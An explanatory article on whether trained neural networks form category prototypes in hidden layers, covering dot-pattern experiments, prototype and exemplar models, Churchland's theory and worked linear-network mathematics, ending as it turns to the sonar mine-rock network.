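# Prototypes in hidden layers: how trained neural networks respond correctly to inputs they never saw

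## The claim, and four things it can mean

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns from examples to sort or predict things. A network trained on many pictures of dogs will usually label a new dog correctly, and some networks respond most strongly to a central, average item that never appeared in their training. One common explanation is that the network has formed a prototype of the category somewhere between its input and its output, and that it classifies new cases by how close they are to that prototype. Psychologists were testing this idea on people in the 1960s, and in the 1980s the philosopher Paul Churchland built a theory of knowledge on it, with neural networks as his model.

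### How a small network works

A network consists of connected units. Each unit has a number, its activity, and each connection has a positive or negative weight. To compute a unit's activity, the network multiplies the activity of each unit that feeds into it by the weight of the connection, then adds up the products. Knapp and Anderson (1983), in *A Theory of Categorization Based on Distributed Memory Storage*, give an example in which units with activities of 20, −10 and 2 feed another unit through weights of 0.5, 0.2 and −1.0, so that unit's activity is 10 − 2 − 2 = 6. Their model uses this sum as the activity. Most networks then apply a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that turns every negative value into zero. Without a nonlinear function, a stack of layers can compute nothing that a single layer cannot.

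The input layer holds a description of the item, such as the brightness of each point in a picture. The output layer holds the answer. It often has one unit per category, and the most active unit gives the network's choice. The hidden layer lies between them. The trainer supplies the inputs and the right answers but doesn't specify what the hidden units should do, so training determines how they respond.

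Training usually starts with random weights, so the network's first answers are bad. For each example, the training program compares the output with the right answer, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this thousands or millions of times. The procedure includes no instruction to compute an average or a prototype. To check that the network has learned more than its training examples, the trainer sets aside some inputs, called held-out inputs, and uses them only for testing.

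Suppose a hidden layer has three units, and a picture gives them activities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4. Those numbers are the coordinates of a point in a three-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. Every other picture also has a point there. A layer with 500 units has a 500-dimensional activation space, and we can still measure the distance between two points in it. Two pictures that differ in almost every detail can be close together in activation space, and "close to the prototype" usually means close in this sense.

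### The dot patterns

The psychologists Michael Posner and Steven Keele published the experiment behind the prototype idea in 1968. The experimenter scatters nine dots at random and treats the result as a prototype, then makes distorted versions by moving the dots random distances in random directions. *Functional imaging analyses reveal prototype and exemplar representations* gives exact details for a similar procedure. The nine dots start inside the central 30 × 30 area of a 50 × 50 grid, and each dot either stays put or moves within a 20 × 20 area around its starting place, according to a table of probabilities for each level of distortion. The training set contained twelve distorted members of the category but not the prototype. Knapp and Anderson explain that meaningless patterns are useful because people already have an unknown amount of experience with familiar categories such as faces.

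People first learn to sort the distorted patterns and then take a test. Psychology Software Tools reproduces the 1968 abstract alongside its own version of the experiment. In the abstract, Posner and Keele reported that people classified the prototype, which they had never seen, more easily than control patterns from the same category. People were also better at classifying heavily distorted new patterns when the training patterns had varied more. Posner and Keele concluded that people extract information about the central pattern very efficiently, but they could not tell whether this happens during learning or only when the prototype first appears. If it happens only when the prototype appears, people need not have stored a prototype in memory beforehand.

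Hintzman (1986), in *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model*, describes a typical later experiment, in which people learn eighteen patterns in three categories of three, six and nine members. On an immediate test, they commonly do better on the old patterns than on the prototypes. After a delay, which lasts several weeks in some experiments, performance on the old patterns drops to about the level of the prototypes or below it, as Posner and Keele reported in 1970. Among new patterns, people do best on the prototype, next best on mild distortions and worst on severe ones. Learning also transfers better to new patterns in categories with more training members.

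A better or stronger response to a central member that the learner never saw is usually called a prototype effect. Its size depends on the comparison. The prototype routinely has an advantage over other new members of the category, but less regularly over the training patterns. *On the acquisition of pattern encoding skills* (Diamond, 2018) reports that adults were about as accurate on the prototype as on trained patterns, while Knapp and Anderson cite studies in which learners sometimes did better on the prototype.

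### Two ways to classify a new item

A prototype classifier keeps one summary per category. If category c has training members y₁ to yₙ, the summary is their average, and a new item x goes to the category with the nearest average:

m(c) = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ) / n; choose the c with the smallest distance d(x, m(c)).

An exemplar classifier keeps the members (exemplars) themselves. It measures how similar x is to each one and adds up the similarities within each category:

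S(c) = sum of exp(−k · d(x, y)) over all stored members y of c; choose the c with the largest S(c).

The term exp(−k · d) equals 1 when x and y coincide and shrinks by a constant factor with each unit increase in the distance d, so the nearest members count most. k sets how fast it shrinks.

Bowman, Iwashita and Zeithamova (2020), in *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning*, fitted versions of both models to data from people learning two invented species of cartoon animal. The animals had eight either-or features, such as a straight or curled tail. Each species had four training animals, each differing from its species' prototype in two features. They calculated the probability of answering "A" by dividing the similarity to A by the combined similarity to A and B. In the prototype model, they calculated similarity by applying the same falling curve to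 the distance from each prototype.

Their training set shows how the prototype and exemplar models differ. Suppose all features count equally and each differing feature cuts similarity to a quarter of its previous value. Two new animals each differ from the prototype of species A in three features and from that of species B in five. The prototype model gives both animals a 94% chance of the label A. The exemplar model gives 89% to the one that differs from a training animal in a single feature, and 72% to the other, which differs from every training animal in at least three.

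By the same arithmetic, the exemplar model gives the prototype, which was never shown in training, a 99.6% chance of the right label, against 98.9% for the training animals. This is because the prototype differs by six features from every training animal of the other species, whereas each training animal differs by only four from three of them. A system can therefore show a prototype effect without storing a prototype. *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events* makes the same point about human data. Its participants classified new prototypes better than the items they had been told to remember, but stored exemplars can produce that advantage too, so the researchers still needed to fit formal models to judge which account described each person.

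### What "prototype" can mean

Knapp and Anderson use "prototype" to mean an average of a category's instances. In everyday psychology it often means the most typical member, an actual item that people readily accept as a good example. A robin, for instance, is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. Sometimes it means an extreme or ideal member, with every characteristic feature at full strength.

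Bowman and colleagues' animals show how easy it is to confuse the average with the ideal. Suppose we code the eight features of species A's prototype as 1 and the alternatives as 0. The prototype is then a row of eight 1s, but each feature averages 0.75 over the four training animals. No animal can match that average, because each of its features must be either 1 or 0. The row of 1s is the possible animal nearest to the average, so for many purposes the difference is harmless. It matters when we measure strength of response. A unit that adds up the eight features gives 6 to the average, 6 to every training animal and 8 to the row of 1s, so it responds most strongly to an extreme animal that was never in training.

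The philosopher Matthew J. Brown makes a similar distinction for faces in *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now*, on the Blog of the APA. He writes that a network that learns to sort faces as male or female comes to represent a range, with exaggerated male and female faces at the two ends and ambiguous faces at the border. The prototypical faces lie in dense regions between the border and each end.

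In dot-pattern experiments, the "prototype" is the pattern from which the experimenter generated the others. It is close to the average of the training patterns but not identical to it. Hintzman compares the two to the mean of a population and the mean of a sample drawn from it, and he holds that closeness to the sample's mean is what matters for the learner.

### Churchland's account

In *A Neurocomputational Perspective* (1989), Churchland based a general theory of knowledge on small neural networks, including one that distinguished the sonar echoes of mines from those of rocks. On this theory, a network's knowledge is its set of connection weights. Training changes the weights until they divide the hidden layer's activation space into regions that correspond to categories. Each region has a prototype, which Bickle, Mandik and Landreth (2019), in *The Philosophy of Neuroscience*, describe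 as the region's centre point or a small volume within the region. Typical members of a category produce hidden activity near that centre, and odd or damaged ones produce activity at various distances from it. The theory defines similarity, which had long resisted definition, in terms of the distance between points in this space.

Churchland then extended the idea well beyond classification. In *Brainwork*, a largely sympathetic review, McCauley (1993) reports that Churchland held perceiving, categorising and understanding an explanation to be "essentially the same kind of computational achievement". On this view, each consists in activating a prototype, which means producing the right pattern of activity across the hidden units. A biologist who recognises some squiggles under the microscope as mitochondrial DNA thereby understands why they play no central role in meiosis, the cell division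 that makes eggs and sperm. This would explain why understanding so often comes all at once. Churchland proposed to account for most human knowledge in this way, including moral and scientific knowledge.

McCauley's main complaint is that Churchland borrowed the prototype from experimental psychology and then gave psychology too little credit. Psychologists had spent two decades developing the concept and gathering evidence for it, and much of the case that such networks resemble human minds rests on their experiments. Psychology also supplies independent findings for checking a network model, and we lose that check if we treat psychology mainly as something for neuroscience to replace.

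Churchland thought that most scientific revolutions move an existing prototype into a new domain, as when Christiaan Huygens came to treat light as a wave by analogy with sound. McCauley also objects that this describes the discovery without explaining how anyone makes it. A prototype in activation space doesn't supply the new context or spot the analogy, so something else has to.

Churchland wrote that people react to the world in similar ways because their activation spaces have similar partitions, even where their weights differ. But he also wrote that two systems with nearly identical partitions can react and learn differently when they encounter something new, because their weights differ. McCauley notes this tension and thinks that partitions deserve more weight than Churchland sometimes gave them. If Churchland was right about novelty, knowing exactly where familiar inputs fall in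 a network's activation space would not be enough to predict how the network treats an unfamiliar one.

Brown, whose dissertation Churchland chaired, argued in 2026 that the account applies to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He grants that the technology has changed a great deal since the 1980s, but he considers the changes mostly insignificant for philosophy because current models still consist of layers of units with weighted connections. He reasons that human language has structure, so a network that trains on enough of it should form a map of that structure, with concepts as dense regions of the map. Brown concedes that his views may not survive closer scrutiny. In his face example, he expects the map to be accurate only to the extent that the training faces represent the population the network will meet later. His Blog of the APA article reports no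 measurements. The shared architecture makes it reasonable to look for prototypes in a language model, but experiments are needed to show whether they are there.

### Four claims

People who say a network "has learned a prototype" may mean any of the following. In this list, "prototype" and "centre" mean an average.

1. **The network shows a prototype effect.** It responds better, or more strongly, to a category's central member than to other members, although the central member was never in its training set.
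2. **Members of a category cluster round a centre in activation space.** Their hidden activities lie close to a common average, and closer to it than to the averages of other categories.
3. **A single hidden unit stands for the prototype.** One identifiable unit is most active for the central member and carries the category by itself.
4. **The network uses the centre to classify new inputs.** Its answer to a new item depends on how close the item's hidden activity lies to the centre, so that changing this closeness would change the answer.

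Claim 1 concerns only behaviour, so anyone can test it without looking inside the network. The other three describe what happens inside, in increasing detail. Claim 4 can still be true when claim 3 is false, because a centre is a point with one coordinate for every hidden unit and may not belong to any single unit. Churchland saw it this way. *Visual and Non-Visual Analysis in Archaeology* argues against claim 3 more bluntly, saying that a network looks as if it generates and stores prototypes but contains only a set of connection weights.

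The difference between claim 2 and claim 4 is easier to miss. Suppose that the hidden activities of cat pictures cluster around 10 on some line through activation space, and those of dog pictures around 0. A rule that picks the nearer centre puts the border at 5. A rule that computes a weighted sum, without referring to either centre, can put the border there too, and the two rules then give every picture the same label. But a strange picture that lands at 30 is a very poor cat when judged by its distance from the cat centre, and a stronger cat than any in the training set when judged by the weighted sum.

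## Theory: why learning similar examples yields their average, and what a hidden layer adds

A network doesn't need a hidden layer to respond most strongly to a central pattern it was never trained on. Knapp and Anderson showed this with a memory that only adds, and the derivation takes a few lines of algebra.

### A memory that only adds

The memory has two sets of units. One set holds the description of an item, the other holds a response such as the category's name, and every unit in the first set connects to every unit in the second. Call the description f and the response g. Each is a list of activities. When f and g occur together, every weight changes by the product of the activities at its two ends. If the weights start at zero, then after one pairing the whole table of weights is

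A = g fᵀ

which means that the weight from input unit j to output unit i is g(i) times f(j). Now give the memory a new description x. Its output is

A x = g (f · x)

where f · x, the inner product, is the sum of the products of matching entries. So the output is the stored response g, made stronger or weaker by the overlap between x and f. The memory already generalises after a single example, although its design includes no separate step for doing so.

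Further pairings add their changes to the same weights, a scheme known as superposition of traces. Suppose the memory stores n members of one category, all with the response g. Write each member as a central pattern p plus its own deviation d. Then

A = g (f₁ + … + fₙ)ᵀ = n g pᵀ + g (d₁ + … + dₙ)ᵀ

The first term grows in proportion to n. The second is a sum of random, independent deviations that partly cancel, so it grows only with the square root of n. After 100 examples, the ratio of the second term to the first is a tenth of what it was after one. The weights are then close to what they would have been if the memory had been trained only on p, a hundred times.

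For example, let p = (1, 1, 1, 1), and let the category's four members be copies of p with a different sign flipped in each, giving (−1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, 1) and so on. All five patterns have the same length, so none has an advantage from size alone. The memory stores each member separately and never stores p. The responses below are multiples of g.

| Members stored | Stored sum | Response to p | Response to a stored member | Response to a member not yet stored |
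|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 2, 2) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | (1, 1, 1, 3) | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | (2, 2, 2, 2) | 8 | 4 | – |

The unseen p scores lower than a stored member after the network learns one member, the same after two, and higher from the third on. It agrees with every member in three places out of four, so it gains 2 from each. A stored member gains 4 from itself and nothing from the others, because two different members agree in two places and disagree in two, which makes their inner product 0.

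The last column contains zeros because the patterns are so short. With 100 entries instead of four, and four members stored, the total is 392 for p, 388 for a stored member and 384 for a new member. The stored member's total stays 4 above the new member's however many members the memory stores, so the two become harder to tell apart as the totals grow.

In this example the deviations from p don't cancel, because every flip partly opposes p. They add up to −2p, which reduces the stored sum from 4p to 2p without changing its direction. The average of the four members is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is half of p. If we had defined p as the average of the stored examples, the deviations would have cancelled exactly for any n.

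The results in the table follow from a general rule. Among inputs of equal length, the memory responds most strongly to the one that points in the direction of the stored sum, which is also the direction of the average. This memory therefore shows a prototype effect whenever the examples differ and some possible input points in that direction.

### When the centre loses

With dot patterns, there may be no possible input that points in that direction. Knapp and Anderson assumed that each dot produces a bump of activity on a sheet of units. The bump is highest at the dot's position and falls off with distance r as exp(−r/λ), where the length constant λ is the distance at which activity has dropped to 37% of its peak. A nine-dot pattern is the sum of nine bumps. The inner product of two patterns adds up the overlaps of all 81 pairs of dots, one from each pattern, so computing it doesn't require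 matching each dot in one pattern to a dot in the other.

Take one dot of the prototype and suppose that four examples place it at four points around the true position: left, right, above and below, each at distance x. The memory stores the sum of four bumps. The average of four bumps in different places is not a bump in the average place, so no dot pattern produces exactly the stored average. Measuring x in length constants, Knapp and Anderson compared the height of the stored surface at two points:

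at the centre: 4e^(−x)

at an example: 1 + 2e^(−√2·x) + e^(−2x)

The second line is the sum of the example's own peak and the contributions of its two nearer neighbours and the example opposite. The centre is higher than the example only if x is below about 0.692. At x = 0.5 the height is 2.43 at the centre and 2.35 at the example. At x = 1 the heights are 1.47 and 1.62, and at x = 2 they are 0.54 and 1.14. As x approaches zero, both heights approach 4, so the effect disappears at that end too.

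These are heights at single points. The memory's response to a test dot depends on comparing that dot's entire bump with the stored surface. This blunts the sharp peaks, so the centre can produce the strongest response even when the examples are farther apart. Knapp and Anderson simulated the full response for two to 24 examples spaced evenly on a circle, and the centre's advantage peaked at around 20%. In their human experiment, the dots moved by about 1.7 length constants on average, close to the distance that gives the centre its largest advantage. At four length constants, the response to the prototype is at most about 70% of the response to a trained example. Knapp and Anderson estimated that an earlier experiment by Homa and colleagues had used distortions of about that size, and people in that experiment did best on the patterns they had trained on.

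The number of different examples matters as well as their spacing. If one memory stores two examples four times each and another stores eight examples once each, all at the same distance from the centre, both respond equally to the centre, because that response depends only on the eight distances. But the memory with two examples responds much more strongly to a trained example, because four copies of the bump add up there. Knapp and Anderson used this case against a pure prototype model, which stores only the average position and so predicts no difference between the two memories.

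Knapp and Anderson also discuss categories that have no sensible average, such as a capital "A" and a small "a". Suppose the two letters have codes of length 1 that don't overlap. The memory then gives the right name to either letter at strength 1. Presenting the sum of the two codes would produce a response of 2, or 1.41 if the sum were scaled to length 1. By this measure, the best example of the letter is a blend that nobody would write. They thought it more sensible to say that the memory holds two prototypes with one name.

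### One sum, two descriptions

If m is the average of the stored examples, the strength of the memory's response to any input x is

(f₁ + … + fₙ) · x = n (m · x) = f₁ · x + … + fₙ · x

The middle expression is similarity to an average, and the one on the right is summed similarity to every example. They are equal for every input, so no test of the memory's responses could favor one description over the other. Knapp and Anderson conceded that an exemplar model that stored each example separately and used the same measure of similarity would reproduce their results, though they saw no theoretical reason to build one.

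The equality depends on using the inner product. The exemplar classifier described earlier passes each distance through a falling exponential before summing, so the sum over examples generally differs from the similarity to the average. This difference lets experimenters try to tell the two accounts apart.

This memory shows a prototype effect without a hidden layer, so the same effect in a larger network is not enough reason to think that the network's hidden layer holds a prototype.

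### Error correction and the hidden layer

Knapp and Anderson's memory adds the same amount for every example, whether or not its answer was already right. Most networks learn by correcting errors, so their weights stop changing once the outputs match the targets. In the four-entry example with a target of 1 for every member, error correction from zero weights ends at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Each trained member then gets 1 and the unseen p gets 2, so the prototype effect remains. The stronger response to p helps when the strongest output decides the label. If the task is to produce a particular number and the right output for p is also 1, the response is too large.

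In both cases the input code settles in advance which items are alike. A hidden layer allows training to change that. Let W₁ be the weights from input to hidden layer and W₂ the weights from hidden layer to output, and leave out any nonlinear function, so that the hidden activity is h = W₁x and the output is W₂h. For an input x with error e (the target minus the output), one step of training makes these changes:

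change in W₂ = λ e hᵀ

change in W₁ = λ (W₂ᵀe) xᵀ

Here λ is a small learning rate. The term W₂ᵀe is the error passed back through the output weights, and it gives the direction in which changing the hidden activity reduces the error fastest.

Suppose each item has its own input unit, so the inputs for a canary, a salmon and an oak are all equally different from one another. If the canary and the salmon have similar targets and currently get similar outputs, their errors are also similar, and training pushes their hidden activities in similar directions. If the starting weights are small, these pushes soon determine most of each item's hidden activities, so those of the canary and the salmon end up close together. The oak has a different target, so its hidden activities move in a different direction.

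A training step on an input x also changes the hidden activity produced by any overlapping input x′, in proportion to x · x′. This is how a grouping learned from training items can extend to a held-out item.

### Learned axes in a linear network

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out exactly how this learning proceeds from start to finish in a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear function. The hidden layer doesn't let such a network compute anything it couldn't compute without one, but it changes how the network learns. Their solution assumes a small learning rate, small random starting weights and inputs that only identify the item.

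One of their examples has four items, a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, which they described with seven features in the simulation. One feature belongs to all four items, one to the two animals (such as moving) and one to the two plants (such as having roots). Each item also has a feature of its own: flying, swimming, bark or petals. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits the table of items and features into a few patterns, or modes. Each mode has a strength s, a position v for every item and a weight u for every feature. Each entry in the table is the sum of s times u times v over all modes.

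For these four items the strongest mode, with s = 2.65, gives all of them the same position and covers what they have in common. The next, with s = 1.73, puts the animals at +0.5 and the plants at −0.5. Two weaker modes with s = 1 separate canary from salmon and oak from rose. Each mode the network learns becomes an axis in the hidden layer's activation space, and the item's coordinate on it is

h = √a · v

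where a is the amount of the mode's strength that the network has learned so far. It rises from almost nothing to s along an S-shaped curve.

The network takes roughly (τ/s) · ln(s/ε) to learn a mode, where τ depends on the learning rate and ε is the mode's tiny starting strength. It therefore learns strong modes first, and separates animals from plants before it separates canaries from salmon. Without a hidden layer, the time is τ · ln(s/ε), which is almost the same for every mode.

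In between, the network goes through a stage when it has learned only the first two modes. The canary and the salmon then have identical hidden activity, which represents the category average and nothing about the individual members. The output for both is exactly the average of their features: 1 for moving, 0.5 for flying and 0.5 for swimming. Once the network learns the weaker mode, it distinguishes the two animals. Saxe and colleagues plot the network's estimate that a salmon can fly, which rises and later falls back to zero. They compare this to children who believe for a while that worms have bones.

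A category has to stand out from its background before the network learns it at all. Saxe and colleagues considered a category of Kₒ items and K_f features, hidden in a set of Nₒ items and N_f features. Features of the category occur in its items with a high probability p, and everything else occurs with a lower probability q. Learning depends on a single quantity, which they call the category's coherence:

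C = [(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] · KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f)

At C = 1 or below, the network doesn't learn the category. With 1,000 items, 1,600 features and a first factor of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 features has C = 1.26, which is above this threshold, while one of 30 items and 30 features has C = 0.71, which is below it.

### What typical and prototype mean on an axis

Saxe and colleagues define an item's typicality for a distinction as its position v on the corresponding axis. They define the prototype as the list of feature weights u. Each can be calculated from the other. If o(i, m) is the value of feature m for item i, and P is the number of training examples, then

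u(m) = (1/Ps) · sum over items i of v(i) · o(i, m)

v(i) = (1/Ps) · sum over features m of u(m) · o(i, m)

The prototype is an average of the items' features, weighted toward typical items, and an item is typical to the extent that its features match the prototype. No one has to specify beforehand which items belong together or which features matter, because the decomposition determines both at once.

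This average differs from the one in the earlier definitions because the weights v can be negative. For the animal–plant axis, the calculation adds the features of the canary and salmon and subtracts those of the oak and rose. The feature that all four share gets a value of zero, and having roots gets a negative value. The result describes how animals differ from plants, whereas an average animal would include the shared feature at full strength.

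On this definition, the most typical items lie at the ends of the axis. A sparrow is closer to the bird end of a bird–fish axis than a penguin is, and a rose is near zero. The axis contributes s · u(m) · v(i) to the output for feature m, so a more typical item gets a stronger response. Psychologists often link typicality to the middle of a category instead. *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Stable and Flexible Semantic Typicality*, a review of brain research, uses the term "structural typicality" for typicality based on a category's stable central tendency.

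Suppose four birds lie at 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on the axis. Their average is 0.425, so the bird at 0.4 is the most typical by central tendency. By Saxe and colleagues' definition, the most typical bird is the most extreme one, at 0.6.

Each axis matches one distinction only when categories split in two at each level, as in the example. A category that splits into three equal subgroups needs two axes of equal strength to tell them apart, and the mathematics doesn't determine which way those axes point within the plane they share.

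### What the hidden layer leaves open

Different hidden activity can produce the same outputs. If we multiply all hidden activities by an invertible matrix and the output weights by its inverse, every output stays the same. When training starts from small weights, the matrix has to be close to a rotation, which preserves the distances between points. Saxe and colleagues trained pairs of networks from small weights. Within each pair, almost exactly the same items were close together in both networks, although individual hidden units responded quite differently. This is a reason not to expect one hidden unit to stand for the prototype, since a learned axis usually involves many units.

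When the pairs started from large random weights, the two networks again gave the same outputs, but this time they also differed in which items were close together in the hidden layer. Correct classification is therefore not enough to show that members of a category cluster in the hidden layer, even in a network this simple.

The theory also doesn't explain how a network could respond correctly to a completely new item, because the item switches on an input unit whose weights have had no training. Saxe and colleagues therefore teach the network one fact about the new item, which they call a blick, while keeping the output weights fixed. If the fact is that a blick can move, their formula gives 0.5 for flying, 0.5 for swimming and about −0.1 each for bark and petals in the four-item example. These values are close to those of the average animal.

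A new property works in a similar way. Suppose the network learns that the oak has property x by changing only the weights from the hidden layer to that property. It then assigns the property to another item j with strength

(h(j) · h(oak)) / |h(oak)|²

In the middle stage, when the oak and the rose have the same hidden activity, the rose gets the property at full strength and the canary gets 0.21. After training, the rose gets 0.37 and the canary 0.14. Generalisation narrows, as it does in children as they grow older.

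This formula is an inner product, so an item in the same direction from the origin as the oak, but twice as far out, would get the property at strength 2. Saxe and colleagues describe the formula as generalising to items that are close in the hidden layer, but closeness alone doesn't determine the strength.

### Directions and centres

The same is true of the units in most networks. A standard unit's weighted sum, w · x plus a constant, increases without limit as the input moves further along the direction of w. Applying a function that levels off, such as the S-shaped sigmoid, caps the unit's activity but never makes it fall again. A standard unit therefore responds most strongly to inputs far along one direction, rather than to inputs near a particular point.

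A radial unit has a preferred point. Wettschereck and Dietterich give its activity as

exp(−|x − t|² / σ²)

where t is the unit's centre and σ sets the width. The activity is 1 at the centre and falls in every direction, and they note that such centres can be interpreted as prototypes.

A standard unit with the weights (2, 2, 2, 2) from the worked example and no constant outputs 8 for p, 16 for 2p and 80 for 10p. By contrast, a radial unit centred on p with σ² = 4 outputs 1 for p, 0.37 for 2p and for each of the four members, and almost 0 for 10p.

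The two kinds of unit become equivalent if all inputs have the same length. Maruyama, Girosi and Poggio (1992), in *A Connection between GRBF and MLP*, start from the identity

|x − t|² = |x|² + |t|² − 2 x · t

If |x| is always 1, x · t is the only part of the right-hand side that varies with the input. A larger inner product then means a smaller distance, and a standard unit responds most strongly to the input that points in the same direction as its weights. Under this condition the weights act as a template, or prototype, and the peak in the worked example is of this kind.

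Even then the match between the units is incomplete, because a standard unit can have any constant, while a radial unit's centre determines its constant. Maruyama and colleagues found that a sigmoid unit closely resembles a bell-shaped radial unit if its constant is below −|w|. This condition is strict, because it means even the best possible input brings the unit to no more than half its maximum activity. With a higher constant, the unit can respond almost equally to many inputs near the preferred direction, so the prototype barely stands out. In their experiments, networks trained by error correction didn't always meet the condition.

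### Nearest means and weighted sums

Now consider the last step of a classifier, where the network turns hidden activity h into a choice between categories. Applied to h, the prototype classifier described earlier is a nearest-mean rule: it picks the category with the closest class mean m(c), the average hidden activity over its training examples. The identity that Maruyama and colleagues used for inputs applies here too:

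|h − m(c)|² = |h|² − 2 m(c) · h + |m(c)|²

The term |h|² is the same for every category, so it can't affect the choice. If we drop it and divide the rest by −2, the smallest distance becomes the largest value of

m(c) · h − ½|m(c)|²

This is a linear readout, a weighted sum of the hidden activities plus a constant. Its weights are the class mean, and its constant is minus half the mean's squared length. The two rules choose the same category for every h, regardless of the length of h or the shape of the categories.

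Without the constant, an item can be assigned to a category whose mean is not the nearest. Knapp and Anderson's memory has no such constant. When it holds several categories, it assigns an item to the one whose stored sum has the largest inner product with the item. Suppose two categories with equally many examples have means at 10 and 4 on a line, and an item falls at 5. The inner products with the means are 50 and 20, so the memory assigns the item to the category at 10, although the item is much closer to the other mean. With the constants, the scores are 50 − 50 = 0 and 20 − 8 = 12, so the item is assigned to the nearer category.

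The rules agree on labels, but the readout's score doesn't measure closeness to the mean. In the earlier cat-and-dog example, the cat readout is 10h − 50, so a typical cat at h = 10 scores 50, and the strange picture at h = 30 scores 250.

We can also run the algebra backwards. Take any linear readout, with weights w(c) and constant b(c) for each category. Choosing its largest score is the same as choosing the smallest value of

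|h − w(c)|² − k(c), where k(c) = |w(c)|² + 2b(c)

So every linear readout is a weighted nearest-centre rule. The centre for category c is w(c), and an offset k(c) is subtracted from the squared distance to that centre. The offset is zero when the constant for c is minus half the squared length of w(c).

But the centres need not be near the data. In the same example, centres at 6 and 4, or at 105 and −95, give exactly the same labels as the true means at 10 and 0. Adding the same list of numbers to every category's weights also moves every centre without changing any label, because it changes all the scores for a given input equally.

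For any linear readout, the algebra guarantees a set of centres that reproduces the network's labels, so finding such centres is no evidence that the network has learned prototypes. To show that it has, a researcher must show that the readout's weights match the class means, apart from differences that don't affect the labels. The weights nearly match the means in neural collapse, a pattern that can appear late in the training of image classifiers.

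## Simulations in small networks

The early networks were small enough for researchers to print every weight on a page. They were trained on artificial data, and in several cases the researchers generated each category from a prototype and then found that the network had recovered that prototype.

### Fifty dogs

McClelland and Rumelhart (1985), in *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, imagined a little boy who sees many dogs, each only once and each with a different name. Every dog is a slightly distorted version of a typical dog. They modelled his memory as a module of 24 units, 8 for the dog's name and 16 for its appearance. The typical dog, or prototype, was a random row of sixteen +1s and −1s. To make each dog, they flipped each of these values with a probability of 0.2 and added a random name. They trained the module on 50 of these dogs.

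Every unit in the module connects to every other unit but not to itself. It receives an external input, which is the +1 or −1 in the pattern, and an internal input, which is the weighted sum of the other units' activities. Together these push its activity towards +1 or −1, while a decay term pulls it back towards zero. After 50 rounds the activities have settled, and the weight from unit j to unit i changes by

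S · (external input to i − internal input to i) · activity of j

where S sets the size of the change. Learning stops when the other units supply exactly the input that unit i gets from outside, so the module can then fill in a missing part of a pattern from the rest. Without the ban on self-connections, each unit could simply learn to copy its own input. In an eight-unit example, a pattern produces activities of 0.5 in size before learning and 0.7 after ten presentations.

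After the 50 dogs, the module responded more strongly to the prototype than to any distortion of it, and it could complete the prototype from a part. McClelland and Rumelhart describe this result only in words. The module learned no name for the prototype, because every dog had a different name. The most recent dogs also left traces in the weights that later dogs had not yet corrected.

The prototype may have appeared among the module's training examples. With 16 values and a flip probability of 0.2, each dog has a 2.8% chance of having no flips, which makes it an exact copy of the prototype. The chance of at least one copy among 50 dogs is 76%, and the published procedure has no step for removing copies. A strict test of the response to an unseen item would have excluded them, but the result hardly depends on them because one or two dogs out of 50 contribute little to the weights.

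The design also favours the prototype. On average, a dog differs from the prototype in 3.2 of the 16 values and from another dog in 5.1. The prototype is therefore closer to the training dogs than they are to one another, and a memory that superimposes its traces will respond to it strongly for the reasons Knapp and Anderson gave.

### Dogs, cats and bagels

A second simulation stored three categories in the same weights. The dog and cat prototypes agreed in 12 of their 16 visual values, a correlation of 0.5. The bagel prototype was uncorrelated with both. Each category now had a single name, uncorrelated with the other two. McClelland and Rumelhart trained the module on 50 distortions of each name-picture pair, flipping each value with a probability of 0.1.

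They then tested the network with the undistorted patterns. Each name produced the right sign on all 16 visual units, and each picture produced the right sign on all eight name units. The activities were mostly between 0.3 and 0.5 in size, and the dog pattern didn't interfere with the cat pattern.

A purely additive memory would have done worse. If it had stored one copy of each prototype with its name, the dog picture would have evoked "dog" at strength 1 and "cat" at strength 0.5, because the pictures overlap by half. Error correction removes the unwanted "cat" response by relying more on the values that distinguish the two animals. But a fragment that dogs and cats share is unavoidably ambiguous and still produces a blend.

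The names weren't necessary. When the researchers repeated the training with all the name units set to zero, any distinctive part of a dog, cat or bagel still brought back the rest of the right pattern. This time the module had no labels showing which pictures belonged together, and it wasn't given the number of categories. But the researchers had designed the pictures to fall into three well-separated groups.

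In a third simulation, the boy knows two particular dogs, Rover and Fido, and also sees other dogs in the park. The module learned the prototype under the name "dog" and both individuals under their own names. Rover's picture differed from the prototype in only one value, but the module still gave Rover and the prototype the right names because it had strong weights from that value to the name units on which "Rover" and "dog" differ.

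McClelland and Rumelhart also trained a module on eight families of patterns, each made up of ten distortions of a random prototype. They then tested it on new distortions of those prototypes and on patterns from outside the families. The module responded faster and more strongly to the new distortions. Recent presentation of a member of the same family strengthened the response further, most of all when that member was identical to the test item. The weights therefore kept some information about particular examples as well as about the prototypes.

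These results support the first of the four claims, the prototype effect. They can't support the other three, because the module has no hidden layer. The designers chose a fixed meaning for each of its 24 units, and training changes only the connections. *Neural Network Learning Algorithms* (Sejnowski, 1988) describes this as a severe limitation of this whole class of models, because the input or the output fixes every unit and leaves none free to form a new internal representation.

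McClelland and Rumelhart wrote that superimposed traces can yield "the functional equivalent of abstract representations", and that the module behaves as though it had learned prototypes. They warned against treating the module as a prototype extractor, since it picks up whatever structure the patterns have, within limits. It can learn a set of patterns perfectly only if each unit's input is a weighted sum of the other units' activities.

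### Mines and rocks

The sonar network that Churchland used as an example has a hidden layer, and its inputs came from real objects. In *Analysis of Hidden Units in a Layered Network*, Gorman and Sejnowski (1988) trained it to tell echoes of a metal cylinder, which stood in for a mine, from echoes of a roughly cylindrical rock. The data's documentation, *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, maintained by Scott Fahlman, lists 111 echoes from the cylinder and 97 from the rock, recorded from many angles. Each echo is represented by 60 numbers between 0 and 1, one for the energy in each frequency band.

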